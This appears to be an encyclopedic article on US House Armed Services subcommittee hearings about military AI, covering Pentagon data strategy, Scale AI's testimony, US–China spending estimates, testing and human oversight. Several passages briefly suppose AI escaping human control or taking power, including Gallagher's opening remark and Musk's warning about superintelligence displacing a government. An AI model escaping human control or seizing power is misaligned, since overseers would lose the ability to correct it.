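# House Armed Services Committee hearings on artificial intelligence on the battlefield

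## The subcommittee, the Pentagon's AI office and Craig Martell's first testimony in March 2023

A subcommittee of the US House Armed Services Committee holds hearings at which members question Pentagon officials, company heads and analysts about military uses of AI. The current series began in March 2023, when the first permanent head of the Pentagon's AI office testified, and runs to May 2026, after the US military had used AI for targeting in the war with Iran. The best known hearing is "Man and Machine: Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield" of 18 July 2023, where Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, testified.

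The committee oversees the Department of Defense and the National Nuclear Security Administration. It shapes policy mainly by drafting the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *House Armed Services Committee*. In February 2021 the committee replaced its subcommittee on intelligence and emerging threats with two new ones, as Defense One's *House Lawmakers Split Oversight of Cyber, Intel* (2021) reported. One was the CITI subcommittee, now the Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation. Under the committee's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services* (2026), its remit includes AI, cyber operations, information technology, science and technology, software purchasing and the electromagnetic spectrum (the radio frequencies that radars, jammers and phones use).

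Under the same rules, a witness files a written statement at least 48 hours before the hearing and then summarises it aloud. Each member gets five minutes, including the witness's answers, so a long reply leaves less time for other questions. Members can send further "questions for the record" afterwards, which the witness answers in writing. The replies go into the printed transcript, which may appear a year later. The subcommittee can vote to close a hearing to the public for classified matters.

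Testimony at a hearing does not bind the department. To compel it to act, members have to put the requirement into law, and even then they may still wait. At the March 2023 hearing, Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, complained that the department had been two full years late with a cybersecurity framework for its suppliers that Congress had required in the 2020 act.

### Project Maven, the ethical principles and the new office

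Much of what the subcommittee now asks about goes back to Project Maven. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded it on 26 April 2017 with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team started with drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. Work told it to organise data labelling, build or buy algorithms to detect and classify objects, find the computing power, and fit the results into existing programs in 90-day sprints.

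Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, gave details later that year in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The team was starting with 38 classes of objects and hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Cukor added that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". He called preparing the data "inherently governmental". The department's own analysts and engineers were cleaning it up and labelling it with the help of a commercial labelling company's services.

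In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five AI ethical principles, as the Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) reported. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, had proposed them in its *DIB AI Principles supporting document*. According to the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look*, AI must be responsible, meaning that people exercise judgment and care and remain answerable for it. It must be equitable, with deliberate steps against unintended bias, and traceable, so that relevant staff understand how it works and can audit its methods and data. It must also be reliable, with well-defined uses, and governable. Margie Palmieri, deputy head of the Pentagon's new AI office, explained to the subcommittee in May 2022 that governable means being able to deactivate a system that does not do what it should.

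Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Palmieri at that hearing that the principles were right but that Russia and China would ignore them, which would give their weapons "a massive advantage" in a fight of AI against AI. He wanted to keep the principles and reach an international agreement that would put others under similar limits, and he compared the moment to the one that produced the Geneva Convention.

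Palmieri's office was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO, an abbreviation also used for the officer who leads it. According to OODA Loop's *DoD Announces New Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)* (2021), Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, created the post in a December 2021 memo, effective 1 February 2022, and had the officer report directly to her. The office absorbed four earlier bodies: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, created in 2018, which had tried to spread AI projects through the department; the office of the Chief Data Officer; the Defense Digital Service; and Advana, a platform that pools the department's business data. By May 2022 it had about 250 people, more than half of them with some technical background.

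The subcommittee and its predecessors had taken testimony on military AI before. At a hearing on 11 December 2018, the research official Lisa Porter told members that the US was ahead but in danger of losing its lead, and the chief information officer, Dana Deasy, could not yet tell James Langevin how the department would make sure it owned its data (House Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*, 2019). John Sherman, the CDAO's acting head, gave the office's first testimony on 18 May 2022, with Palmieri beside him (House Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense Information Technology, Digital Developments, and Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

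### Martell's hierarchy of needs

Craig Martell took over in June 2022 as the first permanent CDAO. He had taught machine learning at the Naval Postgraduate School and run machine-learning teams at LinkedIn, Dropbox and Lyft. He first testified before Congress on 9 March 2023, alongside Sherman, who was by then only chief information officer. The session lasted 78 minutes. A fair part of the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Defense in a Digital Era* (2024), has little to do with AI. Members asked about 5G spectrum, a cyberattack on Suffolk County and the time aircrew at a Virginia air base lose logging on to their computers.

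Martell's plan was a "hierarchy of needs", with talent, culture and leadership at the bottom, along with the storage, security and computing that Sherman's office supplied. Talent took up the most time. Instead of hiring people for life, Martell proposed something like a long apprenticeship for those who might just miss a Silicon Valley job. They would leave with better prospects, which would attract the next group. Ro Khanna, the California Democrat who was the subcommittee's senior minority member, disliked the idea of settling for the second tier, and pointed out that Vint Cerf, by then at Google, had come from the Pentagon's own research agency. Military career paths may be a bigger obstacle. Martell told William Keating of Massachusetts that an officer may hold a data job for one tour and then move on, and that promotion does not depend on having done it well.

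The second layer was data quality, which Martell called his "number-one priority". In his written testimony, the Department of Defense's *Statement for the Record* (2023), he defined good data as visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. That means someone in another command should be able to find a dataset, access it, understand it and combine it with their own. Advana already connected more than 390 data sources and had over 31,000 users, but it was strongest in areas such as finance, logistics and personnel. For combat data, Martell's office was separately building a "data integration layer" to let the services' different systems pass information to commanders.

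Analytics came third. Martell meant dashboards that show commanders what they own and where it is ("Sounds simple. Remarkably important."). In his written statement, he reported that when his team asked commanders across the force what digital tools they wanted, the most common request was for better analytics and dashboards. Most of the department's existing applications used figures collected monthly or quarterly, and senior meetings relied on PowerPoint.

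AI was the top layer. Martell said that the order was a logical one, and that his office would work on every layer at once without waiting for perfect data. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, doubted that the department could clean its data fast enough to help troops in a fight. Martell agreed that the cleaning was slow. Under his rule of "no new bad", new systems would have to produce good data from the start. The department would repair old systems as their contracts came up for renewal, and would act on dirty data in the meantime.

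### Scaffolding, and who should label the data

Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the subcommittee, twice asked Martell what he meant by the "scaffolding" that AI needed. The written statement defines it more fully as the infrastructure, data, tools, services and best practices that any developer, inside or outside government, can use to build AI for national security. It includes shared catalogues of models, a common software library, data labelling as a service, and test and evaluation, which means checking that a system works as intended. A planned set of testing tools would measure how well a model performs under changed conditions and deliberate attack, and whether people can understand its output.

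Martell told the committee that companies would build the best AI products, but that only the department could do some of the work around them well, such as labelling. A model learns to pick out an object on the battlefield from thousands of examples that a person has marked as "this is A, this is B", and the military has the experts who can tell A from B. "Currently, we give that to industry as a responsibility," Martell said, and he wanted the department to take it back "because that's our IP". He had begun to describe "the other side" of this scaffolding around the product, probably testing, when Gallagher's five minutes ran out.

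This was a firmer position than Deasy had offered Langevin in 2018. It is also hard to reconcile with Cukor's account of Maven, because he had said data preparation was inherently governmental in 2017, and the department as a whole had evidently not treated it that way since. The case for ownership is good because a department that holds its own labels can retrain a model with a different vendor and does not pay twice for its own expertise. Ownership also fits the market Martell had in mind, where any supplier, down to "three guys in a garage", could plug an application into the shared data layer. He did not address the labour involved. The people best able to label drone footage are the analysts whose time Maven was supposed to save. Four months later Wang, whose company sells labelling, brought the subcommittee his own proposals on data.

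### How to tell whether it worked

Gallagher asked how the subcommittee should judge Martell the next time he came. Martell asked to be judged on outcomes rather than on counts of meetings or dollars. He suggested measuring how quickly the department can field a new capability once the supporting infrastructure exists, how much each combatant command and each meeting of three-star officers bases its decisions on data, and how soon people use a tool after delivery, since one that "just sits on the shelf" has achieved nothing. He admitted that it was "still unclear to me how we are going to measure these things" at the level of detail required.

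The admission was fair, because the middle measure is unreliable. Martell measured data-driven decisions by counting the dashboards in use, but a general can have a dashboard open and still decide as before. This measure is closer to the effort-based metrics he had just rejected than he seemed to notice.

Gallagher pressed on a related weakness in the second round. The Pentagon had tried to join up its information systems at least twice before, as the Global Information Grid and the Joint Information Environment, and he asked whether Martell had studied why those efforts failed. Martell replied that he had "tried very hard to ignore history" because he feared absorbing the old ways of doing things. In the same answer he blamed the failures on rigid requirements written long before delivery, though he had apparently not checked this explanation. Gallagher closed by asking Martell to think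 through what the department could deliver to its troops within two years.

### The dispute over China

Gallagher opened the hearing by citing a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, which found that China led high-impact research in most critical technologies, including AI. Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, also saw China as ahead and suggested that the US first had to catch up.

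Martell said the US was "as far ahead as anyone" on technology and talent, though he saw some danger on talent. He said China differed in "doubling down on high-quality data and high-quality compute", while the US had the compute but still needed to get the data right. Gaetz said most analysis he had seen put China well ahead, and Martell offered to continue the discussion behind closed doors.

Gaetz then asked whether China collected data from offshore oil rigs or from the cranes it sells to American ports. He also raised the Chinese-made DJI drones that American police forces fly. Martell at first deferred to the closed session, then conceded that his expertise on China did not go that far. But he said that most algorithms are commodities anyone can get, and that if China is gathering data from more places, that will produce robust AI.

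This concession matters more than his opening denial. If everybody has the algorithms, who fields the better system will depend more on data, where Martell himself said the US had work to do. But Gaetz's cranes are weaker evidence than he supposed. Porter had warned in 2018 that systems trained on one type of data typically do badly on another, as when a model trained on internet pictures is given drone imagery. Crane records might help China with espionage or logistics, but they will be of little use in training a model to recognise a tank. Neither Gaetz nor Martell gave a figure in open session, and the Australian ranking covered research rather than working weapons, so the public record on who was ahead had changed little since Porter's remarks.

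In open session, no member asked about the ethical principles or human control of weapons, although Martell's written statement has a paragraph on responsible AI.

### The written answers

Patrick Ryan, a New York Democrat, asked how soon the data integration layer would exist. Martell replied in writing after the hearing that a first prototype would be ready by the end of May 2023, for an experiment in June and July, with new versions every quarter.

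Two members sent written questions about Sherman's area of responsibility. Moulton, who did not speak at the hearing, asked what it would cost to replace encryption that quantum computers may one day break. Sherman did not expect better projections until the fiscal 2026 plans. At the hearing, Pat Fallon of Texas had asked what AI could do for cyber defense, and Martell answered that it could spot unusual movements on a network. In writing, Fallon asked why troops could not use their own phones for work, and Sherman pointed to an August 2022 policy that lets each part of the department set up a program allowing this.

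Gallagher asked about money for Maven. The project had by then produced the Maven Smart System, command software that shows data, possible targets and workflows on one screen, and several combatant commanders wanted more of it. Martell answered that his office had received $36.8 million in fiscal 2023 to bring AI into the commands. He said this would pay for a limited rollout to each geographic command until the end of 2023 but would not meet demand. For fiscal 2024 he requested $225.5 million: $127.5 million for command applications, $54 million for the data layer and $44 million for experiments. The applications would include the Maven Smart System "or alternative capabilities", so he had not yet committed the department to it.

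## July 2023: the case for more money and data to compete with China

On 18 July 2023, four months after Martell's appearance, the subcommittee heard from three people outside government. Gallagher opened the 91-minute hearing by banning acronyms and jargon, because he wanted a discussion that "your average American can understand". The transcript is the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024).

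Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI in 2016 and was its chief executive at the time. He has since left to lead AI at Meta. Klon Kitchen was a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Haniyeh Mahmoudian was the AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, and told members that the military was not her area of expertise.

Wang had a commercial interest in the subject. Scale prepared and labelled data for the US government, and its partners included the CDAO, the Army and the Air Force. It was building a data system for the Army's robotic combat vehicles with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in technology from commercial companies. Military planners were also using a Scale product called Donovan in exercises. Gallagher mentioned that the Pentagon was a Scale customer, but only to explain why Wang would know about the Pentagon's data. No member asked how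 the contracts might affect his advice.

### Wang's plan

Wang's plan, which he called "AI Overmatch", had five parts: more money for AI, better use of military data, test and evaluation, new projects like Maven, and AI training for the department's workforce. He cited Scale's own work in the parts on data, testing and training, so the department might well have bought more from Scale if it had followed the plan. He was open about this work, and his advice could still be right.

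Wang gave little evidence for his proposals on new projects and training. He wanted Congress to fund "pathfinder" programs that would develop AI for combat, and said that none had begun in the six years since Maven. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a pathfinder, because Scale was itself working on an Army program for robotic vehicles. When Gallagher asked why there had been no new ones, Wang talked about the value of data and the department's fragmentation but did not address the pathfinders. On training, his example was a centre in St. Louis where Scale had created more than 300 jobs, from entry-level labellers to machine-learning engineers. The example shows that Scale can hire people, but it is weak evidence that the Pentagon can retrain its own.

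### The 22 terabytes

Wang returned to data repeatedly in his answers. He said the US military has the world's largest fleet of hardware, which generates 22 terabytes of data a day, far more than China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), produce. But he said the Pentagon wastes most of it, because hard drives full of data end up in closets or get overwritten. He argued that if every service sent its data to one central repository, and people then labelled it, the US would have more AI-ready data than China could match, an advantage he called "pretty insurmountable".

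The 22-terabyte figure dates from 2017 and covers only part of the Pentagon's data. Wang's written statement cites Defense News' *Pentagon tech advisers target how the military digests data* (2017), which applies the figure to the whole Pentagon. It came from Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, a defense intelligence official, who was addressing an advisory panel called the Defense Innovation Board. According to the board's signed *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017), Shanahan was describing only what the Air Force's intelligence and surveillance operation collected. The Pentagon's total for 2023 was presumably larger.

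Still, 22 terabytes is not very much. Defense News pointed out that Facebook was already handling more than 500 terabytes a day in 2012, and Eric Schmidt, the Google chairman who led the panel, said that modern computing could easily handle that much. So volume alone can't give a lasting advantage. Wang claimed that the US produced more military data than China "by orders of magnitude", but gave no figure for the PLA.

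There is better support for a claim about the kind of data. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study of the PLA's purchases by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says the PLA had struggled to get some of the data its weapons need, such as radar signatures for recognising targets, partly because it has so little operational experience. The US has that experience, but much of it comes from counterterrorism rather than war against a military like China's. Shanahan's sensors were mainly on drones, and he proposed starting with their video from counterterrorism operations. A model trained on that video will need other data before it can identify a Chinese warship.

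Wang's claim about waste is plausible because Scale worked with the department's data, but he offered no audit of how much the department loses. The 2017 meeting suggests a harder problem than misplaced drives. Bess Dopkeen, a Pentagon cost analyst, told the panel that the large amount of data people assumed existed did not, at least in acquisition, because nobody had set out to collect it. She added that offices resisted sharing the data they had because doing so invited oversight and let others encroach on their work. Brigadier General Chance Saltzman of the Air Force disagreed with her about operations, saying that the data existed there but nobody pulled it together in time.

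If Dopkeen was right about the incentives, a repository will stay half empty however well it is built. Patrick Ryan, a New York Democrat, touched on this problem when he asked whether the change could come from the top down. Wang replied that it had to come from both the top and the bottom, and that the person who takes a hard drive off a military platform must understand the value of its data. But someone who understands that value may also be less willing to share the data.

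Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, asked Wang which single reform he would impose. He chose the repository, along with a plan to fill it and label as much of the data as possible, and warned that this would take years. Nobody at the July hearing raised the question of security, but the 2017 panel had worried that a central repository would give an adversary a single place to find the department's secrets. Milo Medin, a member of that panel, replied that consolidated storage is easier to guard because its owner can control and log access. Schmidt said the aim was to reduce thousands of data centres to hundreds, not to build a single store.

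Nobody asked who would do the labelling, either. Martell had told the same subcommittee in March that he wanted to take that work back from industry, which directly threatened part of Scale's business. Wang praised the CDAO for "pushing forward the topic of data labeling" and said no more about it.

Ro Khanna asked whether China's surveillance of its own citizens gave it the data that military AI needs. Wang said it would be "of very limited help", and Kitchen agreed that well-curated military data would be decisive, at least for tactical uses. But in reply to Khanna's previous question, Wang had conceded that the contest over military data was "a jump ball" for now, so the insurmountable advantage he predicted depended on the Pentagon carrying out the whole plan. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a February 2026 study of the PLA's purchasing requests, found the PLA trying to generate,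 augment and combine growing quantities of data.

### Does China spend more?

Khanna said in his opening remarks that China was spending almost ten times as large a share of its military budget on AI as the US was. Wang said that China was spending three times as much in total. These claims can both be true because the US military budget is much larger. China's official defense budget for 2023 was $225 billion, according to AFP's *China says defence budget to increase 7.2 percent in 2023* (2023). The US budget was $816 billion, or 3.6 times as much, according to Editorji's *China hikes defence budget by 7.2% to $224 bn* (2023).

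Wang said the PLA spent 1 to 2 percent of its budget on AI and the Pentagon spent 0.1 to 0.2 percent. That works out to about $2.3 to $4.5 billion for the PLA and $0.8 to $1.6 billion for the Pentagon, so the PLA spent ten times the share of its budget but about 2.8 times as much money. Slotkin later said China was investing "at least 3 times, and in some cases 10 times" the American amount, which mixed the comparison of dollars with the comparison of budget shares.

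The American figure in the comparison is sound. Congress had appropriated $1.2 billion for the Pentagon's AI in fiscal 2023, and the department had requested $1.8 billion for 2024, according to a budget summary by the law firm Pillsbury. The Chinese figure is much less reliable because Beijing does not disclose its total government spending on AI, as Gregory Allen (2023) had told a congressional commission on China three months earlier.

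Wang's written statement bases the claim that China spends three times as much on AI on a comparison of $14.75 billion for China with $5.5 billion for the US government. The Chinese figure traces back to CGTN's *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023), which reports it as a forecast by the market research firm IDC for China's whole AI market, including spending by companies as well as the state. The American figure covers only federal agencies. IDC's *Worldwide Spending on AI-Centric Systems Forecast to Reach $154 Billion in 2023* (2023) provides the comparable American figure, attributing more than half of the world total to the US. Measured by whole markets, the US was outspending China by about five to one.

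Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, asked how the comparison would change if private money were added. Wang agreed that American private investment was "an incredible sum". He then applied the threefold gap to military AI, although the IDC forecast has no bearing on that subject. McCormick was mistaken in believing that China has no private industry. Most of the PLA's AI suppliers in the CSET study were private companies founded after 2010.

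That study is the best independent check on the military figures, and Wang had probably read it. He told Slotkin that the PLA was investing in adaptive radar systems that "jam and blind" American sensors and information networks, which is nearly word for word a line from its summary. CSET found 343 contracts for AI or autonomy in Chinese procurement records from 2020, or 1.9 percent of the PLA's public contracts. It applied that share to the roughly $86 billion the PLA spends on equipment to get a minimum of $1.6 billion a year. An earlier CSET estimate, which used another method, put the maximum for defense-related AI research at $2.7 billion in 2018. The two estimates give a range of about 0.8 to 1.3 percent of China's official military budget, within the lower half of Wang's range.

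Yet the researchers concluded that the PLA's spending was "likely on par" with the Pentagon's. They put the Pentagon's AI spending in 2020 at $0.8 to $1.3 billion, roughly half their estimate for China, but the Chinese total included autonomous vehicles, which made up more than a third of the contracts. The Pentagon spent a further $1.7 to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems, and including that would probably put the US ahead.

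Neither method is strong. CSET's minimum assumes that AI gets the same share of China's secret purchases as of its public ones, but the researchers thought that the most expensive projects were probably classified. Spending had also grown for three years by the time Wang testified. It would have been fair to say in July 2023 that the PLA was spending at least as large a share of its budget on AI as the Pentagon, very likely a larger one, and that nobody could say in public who was spending more money. Broader measures of defense spending don't settle who was spending more on AI either. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024) puts the 2024 totals at $471 billion for China and $1.3 trillion for the US, a gap similar to the official one.

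The funding increase Wang wanted did not come the following year. The Pentagon again asked for $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025 because Congress and the White House had agreed to cap spending, according to DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn't request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025* (2024).

### Slow procurement

More money helps only if the Pentagon can spend it on the right things in time. Mahmoudian said AI changes too fast for its buying process. When William Keating asked for remedies specific to AI, she suggested standard procedures for evaluating products, so that buyers would not have to start from scratch with each purchase. Wang thought the Pentagon should make more use of the good buying methods it already had. He named the CDAO's Tradewinds program and the Defense Innovation Unit, and later told Ryan that fast buying had to spread beyond "a few innovative cells".

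Outside evidence for this came the same week from Govini, a data company. It compared the top 100 US defense companies with the top American companies working in AI and found a big gap, as Defense One's *US is losing AI edge to China, experts tell lawmakers* (2023) reported. Govini's chief executive, Tara Murphy Dougherty, who like Wang was speaking for a company with something to sell, said that the Pentagon might be attracting newcomers but was not giving them work at scale.

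Keating asked Wang to follow up with specific suggestions. In his one-sentence printed reply, Wang said that Scale was committed to working with Keating's office and the committee on the topic.

### Algorithms, data and hardware

Kitchen compared the US and China on algorithms, data and hardware. He said that a year earlier he would have judged the US ahead in algorithms, China ahead in data, and hardware a toss-up. His written statement, *AI Is a National Security Lifeline* (Kitchen, 2023), explains the doubt about hardware. American companies design the most advanced chips, but factories "deep within China's sphere of influence" make most of them.

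By July 2023 he had become more hopeful on every count. Large language models had come out of American computer science. The new models learned largely from the open internet, to which China has no special access, and synthetic data (examples that a model generates for training other models) might one day reduce China's lead in data further. When Khanna questioned him, he admitted that this last point was partly "aspirational" and that synthetic data would only supplement real data in military use. Export controls now limited China's access to the best chips.

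Wang largely agreed but gave a cautionary example from the previous generation of AI. He said Americans had invented the original techniques for facial recognition, China had then paid for an industry to deploy them, and by 2023 Chinese companies and universities dominated international computer vision competitions. This supports his case better than the spending figures do, because it shows that an American lead in invention may not last.

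Gallagher asked about gaps in the October 2022 chip controls, which still let Chinese buyers get the second-best tier of processors. Kitchen answered that the rules were a first attempt and that the government would tighten them. He also wanted to limit Chinese cloud services. Wang pointed to reports that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and other Chinese firms had bought billions of dollars' worth of processors that year. Earlier American export controls and sanctions had also left gaps, covering only 8 percent of the 273 PLA suppliers that CSET identified in its 2020 sample.

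Gaetz asked which partnerships with allies mattered most. Wang's first choice was the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Kitchen added NATO. Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, said the Five Eyes had taken generations to learn to share with each other, and doubted whether arrangements existed for sharing data where the allies had no joint platform. When Gallagher asked about less obvious partners, Wang named India and the United Arab Emirates, which were both working on their own language models.

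Kitchen worried most about the European Union. He argued that allied forces can work together only if their countries' technology rules are compatible, and that the EU's proposed AI Act was diverging from the American approach. Linking commercial regulation to military cooperation is reasonable in principle, because private companies build most of the technology. But the harms he describes in his statement are commercial, such as compliance costs for start-ups and limits on moving data out of Europe. He gave no example of European rules keeping a military system from an ally.

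### The forecast about censorship

Wang expected Chinese censorship to help the US. He told Keating that Beijing would probably "squash a lot of the technology because it is impossible to censor", and told Nick LaLota that China would be more reluctant to invest in language models for the same reason. This sat awkwardly with his opening statement, in which he said China had launched more than 79 large language models since 2020. Kitchen was more cautious, saying he hoped content controls and repression would bias China's data and so limit its AI.

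It has since failed. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, which Gallagher chaired in 2023, published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They found that these models were widely used across the American economy and performed nearly as well as the best models, while the US had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and quality. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, named Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor among the users.

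The committees also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, Chinese developers have partly avoided the data problems that Kitchen expected to hold them back. Censorship is also probably less of a handicap than it seemed in 2023, when the obvious use for a language model was a chatbot, which might say something embarrassing about the Communist Party. Censorship matters much less for writing code, taking inventory and many military tasks. CSET researchers who read three years of the PLA's procurement documents found that the PLA was actively adopting commercial language models from some of China's top AI companies, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

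## July 2023: human control, testing and the spread of military AI

Gallagher opened the July hearing with three possibilities that had occurred to him while reading about the Korean War. AI might make war more destructive, it might keep soldiers out of danger, or "the machines themselves might somehow take power" and escape human control.

Members asked mainly about China, data and purchasing rather than human control, testing or the spread of military AI. In the second round of questions, Gaetz asked about preventable casualties. Wang replied that moving fuel and other supplies had been one of the largest causes of casualties, and that driverless vehicles could reduce them. In her written statement, Mahmoudian (2023) reported that muscle and joint injuries led to more than 10 million days of restricted duty a year among active-duty soldiers. She thought that wearable sensors and machine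 learning could help predict and prevent some of these injuries.

Slotkin and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about the dangers of others using AI, but no member asked whether AI would make war deadlier. Loss of control came up mostly when members asked the witnesses to judge Elon Musk's views. The Washington Times (2023) noted in its report on the hearing that OpenAI had said that month that it had no plan for stopping a potentially superintelligent AI and was assembling a team to work on one. Nobody asked how a military system might escape control, or what its operators could do about it. Gallagher ended by entering into the record an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen, who considered a Chinese victory in AI the greatest risk.

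### Musk's argument about China

Six days before the hearing, Gallagher and Khanna talked with Musk for an hour on Twitter. Musk said he had warned senior officials in China that a "digital superintelligence" could displace the Communist Party, and that the idea seemed to resonate, according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*. He concluded that Beijing would cooperate on international rules for AI, but admitted to having "some vested interests in China". The reporter Anna Edgerton recorded that Musk placed China on "Team Humanity" and Gallagher placed it on "Team Genocidal Communism". Gallagher also doubted that China had ever played a constructive part in global institutions.

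Gaetz asked Wang to choose between them, and counted him on "Team Gallagher" after Wang said it would be "a stretch to say we are on the same team". Wang noted that China had used facial recognition to suppress the Uyghurs, and he expected it to use newer AI in the same way.

But Wang had not really answered Musk's argument. A government can use AI to repress its people and still fear an AI it can't control. If anything, a party so attached to power has more to fear than most. Gallagher had given a better reply on Twitter, saying that Chinese leaders might take the warning seriously and still not slow down.

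American behaviour at the time supports Gallagher's point. On the day he launched his own AI company, Musk said in the same conversation that he would pause advanced AI if he could. MeriTalk also quoted Gallagher saying a pause would risk losing "our razor-thin advantage" over China, although the remark is not in the printed transcript. If leaders in both countries reason like this, they can share Musk's fear and still race. Each side would need a way to check that the other was slowing down before doing so itself, and nobody at the hearing discussed one.

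### Testing and human oversight

When Gallagher asked about the Pentagon's five ethical principles, Wang called them "great" and said the remaining task was to implement them. He wanted test and evaluation to be a standard part of every AI purchase, from weapons to back-office software, so that the department could check each system against the principles. Scale already did such work and was building the platform for a public test of language models at the hacker conference DEF CON. In a statement to a Senate forum that December, Wang (2023) listed test and evaluation among the services Scale provided to the leading model developers.

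The proposal is sensible but means little until somebody specifies the tests. A tester can measure how often a model mistakes a truck for a tank and check that the off switch works. It is much harder to test in advance whether an officer will exercise judgment, as the principles also require, because that depends on training, orders and time pressure as well as software.

Gaetz seems to have noticed the gap. He told Wang that the subcommittee needed to know the "core principles" of a testing regime and asked him to keep working with members to define them. In the House Armed Services Committee transcript, Wang replied in one sentence that he looked forward to working with the subcommittee and the department on a "comprehensive, risk-based" framework. "Risk-based" is the closest he came to naming a principle, and it presumably means testing a targeting system more rigorously than a payroll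 program.

Gaetz asked how ethicists would view the US, instead of China, sending 100,000 robot doctors to poorer countries. Mahmoudian answered that human control should vary with risk. She said an AI can be left to recommend a film, because a bad recommendation does little harm, but in lethal cases it should supply information and point out patterns, and people should make the decision.

She didn't say where the robot doctors belonged. A rule for such cases would have been useful, because many military uses also fall between a film and a missile strike. For example, software that ranks suspicious vehicles for an analyst makes no lethal decision, but it can influence whom the military attacks.

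Gaetz objected that human oversight would limit how widely the military could deploy AI. Mahmoudian replied that good governance makes expansion easier, because the department can apply the same standards and procedures to each new use. Standard procedures do reduce the work of approving another system, but if a person has to approve each strike, that work still grows with the number of strikes. With a swarm of several hundred drones, people would have to approve targets in batches or the drones would have to wait for approval.

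Nobody asked how much time and information a person needs for that approval to be meaningful, and nobody mentioned Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons.

Mahmoudian's written statement also covers a weakness in Wang's plan, which is that a model can pass its test at purchase and fail later when the conditions or the data change. She wanted governance to cover a system's whole life, from data collection to monitoring after deployment, with people able to intervene and correct the system. She cited the risk management framework recently published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as a model.

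She was more optimistic about explaining how AI reaches its decisions, and wrote that methods for doing so already existed but few developers used them. Kitchen was less sure, and warned in his statement that an AI system can be right without anyone fully understanding how it got there. If so, the Pentagon will struggle to apply its traceability principle to its most capable models.

At the hearing, though, Kitchen worried more about delay. He told Ryan that Congress should treat the risks as challenges "to be managed, not solved". He said safeguards mattered, but the US would miss its opportunity if the government had to satisfy them all before it could begin. This conflicts with Wang's plan if a failed test stops a purchase, and no member asked them to resolve the conflict.

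Kitchen's advice suits logistics software, where mistakes usually do little harm and users can learn from them, but it is a poor fit for weapons, where the first mistake may kill someone. He seems to have recognized the difference. His written statement calls lethal autonomy perhaps the "most contentious challenge" of all and warns against "the loss of human control over life-and-death decisions", but no member took this up.

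### Worst cases

Slotkin asked what worried the witnesses most, and what the worst case might be over the next decade. Kitchen described a more efficient enemy, mainly one with better logistics. Slotkin, thinking of the Russian army's supply failures in Ukraine, accepted the point but said this was "not a scary thing", only a more competent adversary. Wang described China's investment in drone swarms for use in the air, on land and under water. He also worried about deploying AI without proper safeguards, which brought him back to testing.

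LaLota described his bill to make federal agencies more open about using AI in place of human decisions. With 30 seconds left, he asked Mahmoudian, the ethicist on the panel, which risks the committee should know about. She named the risk of falling behind in research.

These are reasonable worries for the near term, but nobody described worse cases, such as two automated forces escalating a clash faster than their commanders could stop it, or a faulty system repeatedly attacking the wrong people. All three witnesses wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, which may explain why they didn't dwell on such cases.

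### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Kim pointed out that very few countries have managed to build nuclear weapons. He asked whether military AI would be different, with a handful of countries developing it and almost any country able to buy it.

Wang expected AI to have an impact similar to that of nuclear weapons but to be "ubiquitous". Armed forces can use it in everything they do, so governments can't contain it the way they might contain a single weapon. Developers were also giving models away. The United Arab Emirates had recently released a language model called Falcon 40B for anyone to download. Kitchen agreed and added that companies were developing most AI for commercial purposes. He said that this, together with open models, amounted to "instant proliferation".

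Both men hoped that US military data would still give the country a lead in military applications. Kim pointed out that a country or company that had the data could train a system and sell it to a government or an armed group that had none. Neither witness answered him directly. Kitchen said the most acute danger from rogue groups was hacking, because generative AI would help them write malicious code and automate attacks. When Fallon asked about ransomware, Kitchen said that Russia had diverted many of the criminal gangs to its war in Ukraine. He expected their attacks to surge again, with AI's help, once the war slowed.

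The wide American use of Chinese open-weight models in 2026 confirms the witnesses' prediction that the underlying technology would spread. But the nuclear comparison is little help in deciding how to respond. Nuclear controls work, to the extent they do, because highly enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make and inspectors can track them, whereas a model is a file that anyone can copy. Governments have a better chance of controlling the finished weapons that Kim asked about, since they can license exports of armed drones much as they do missiles.

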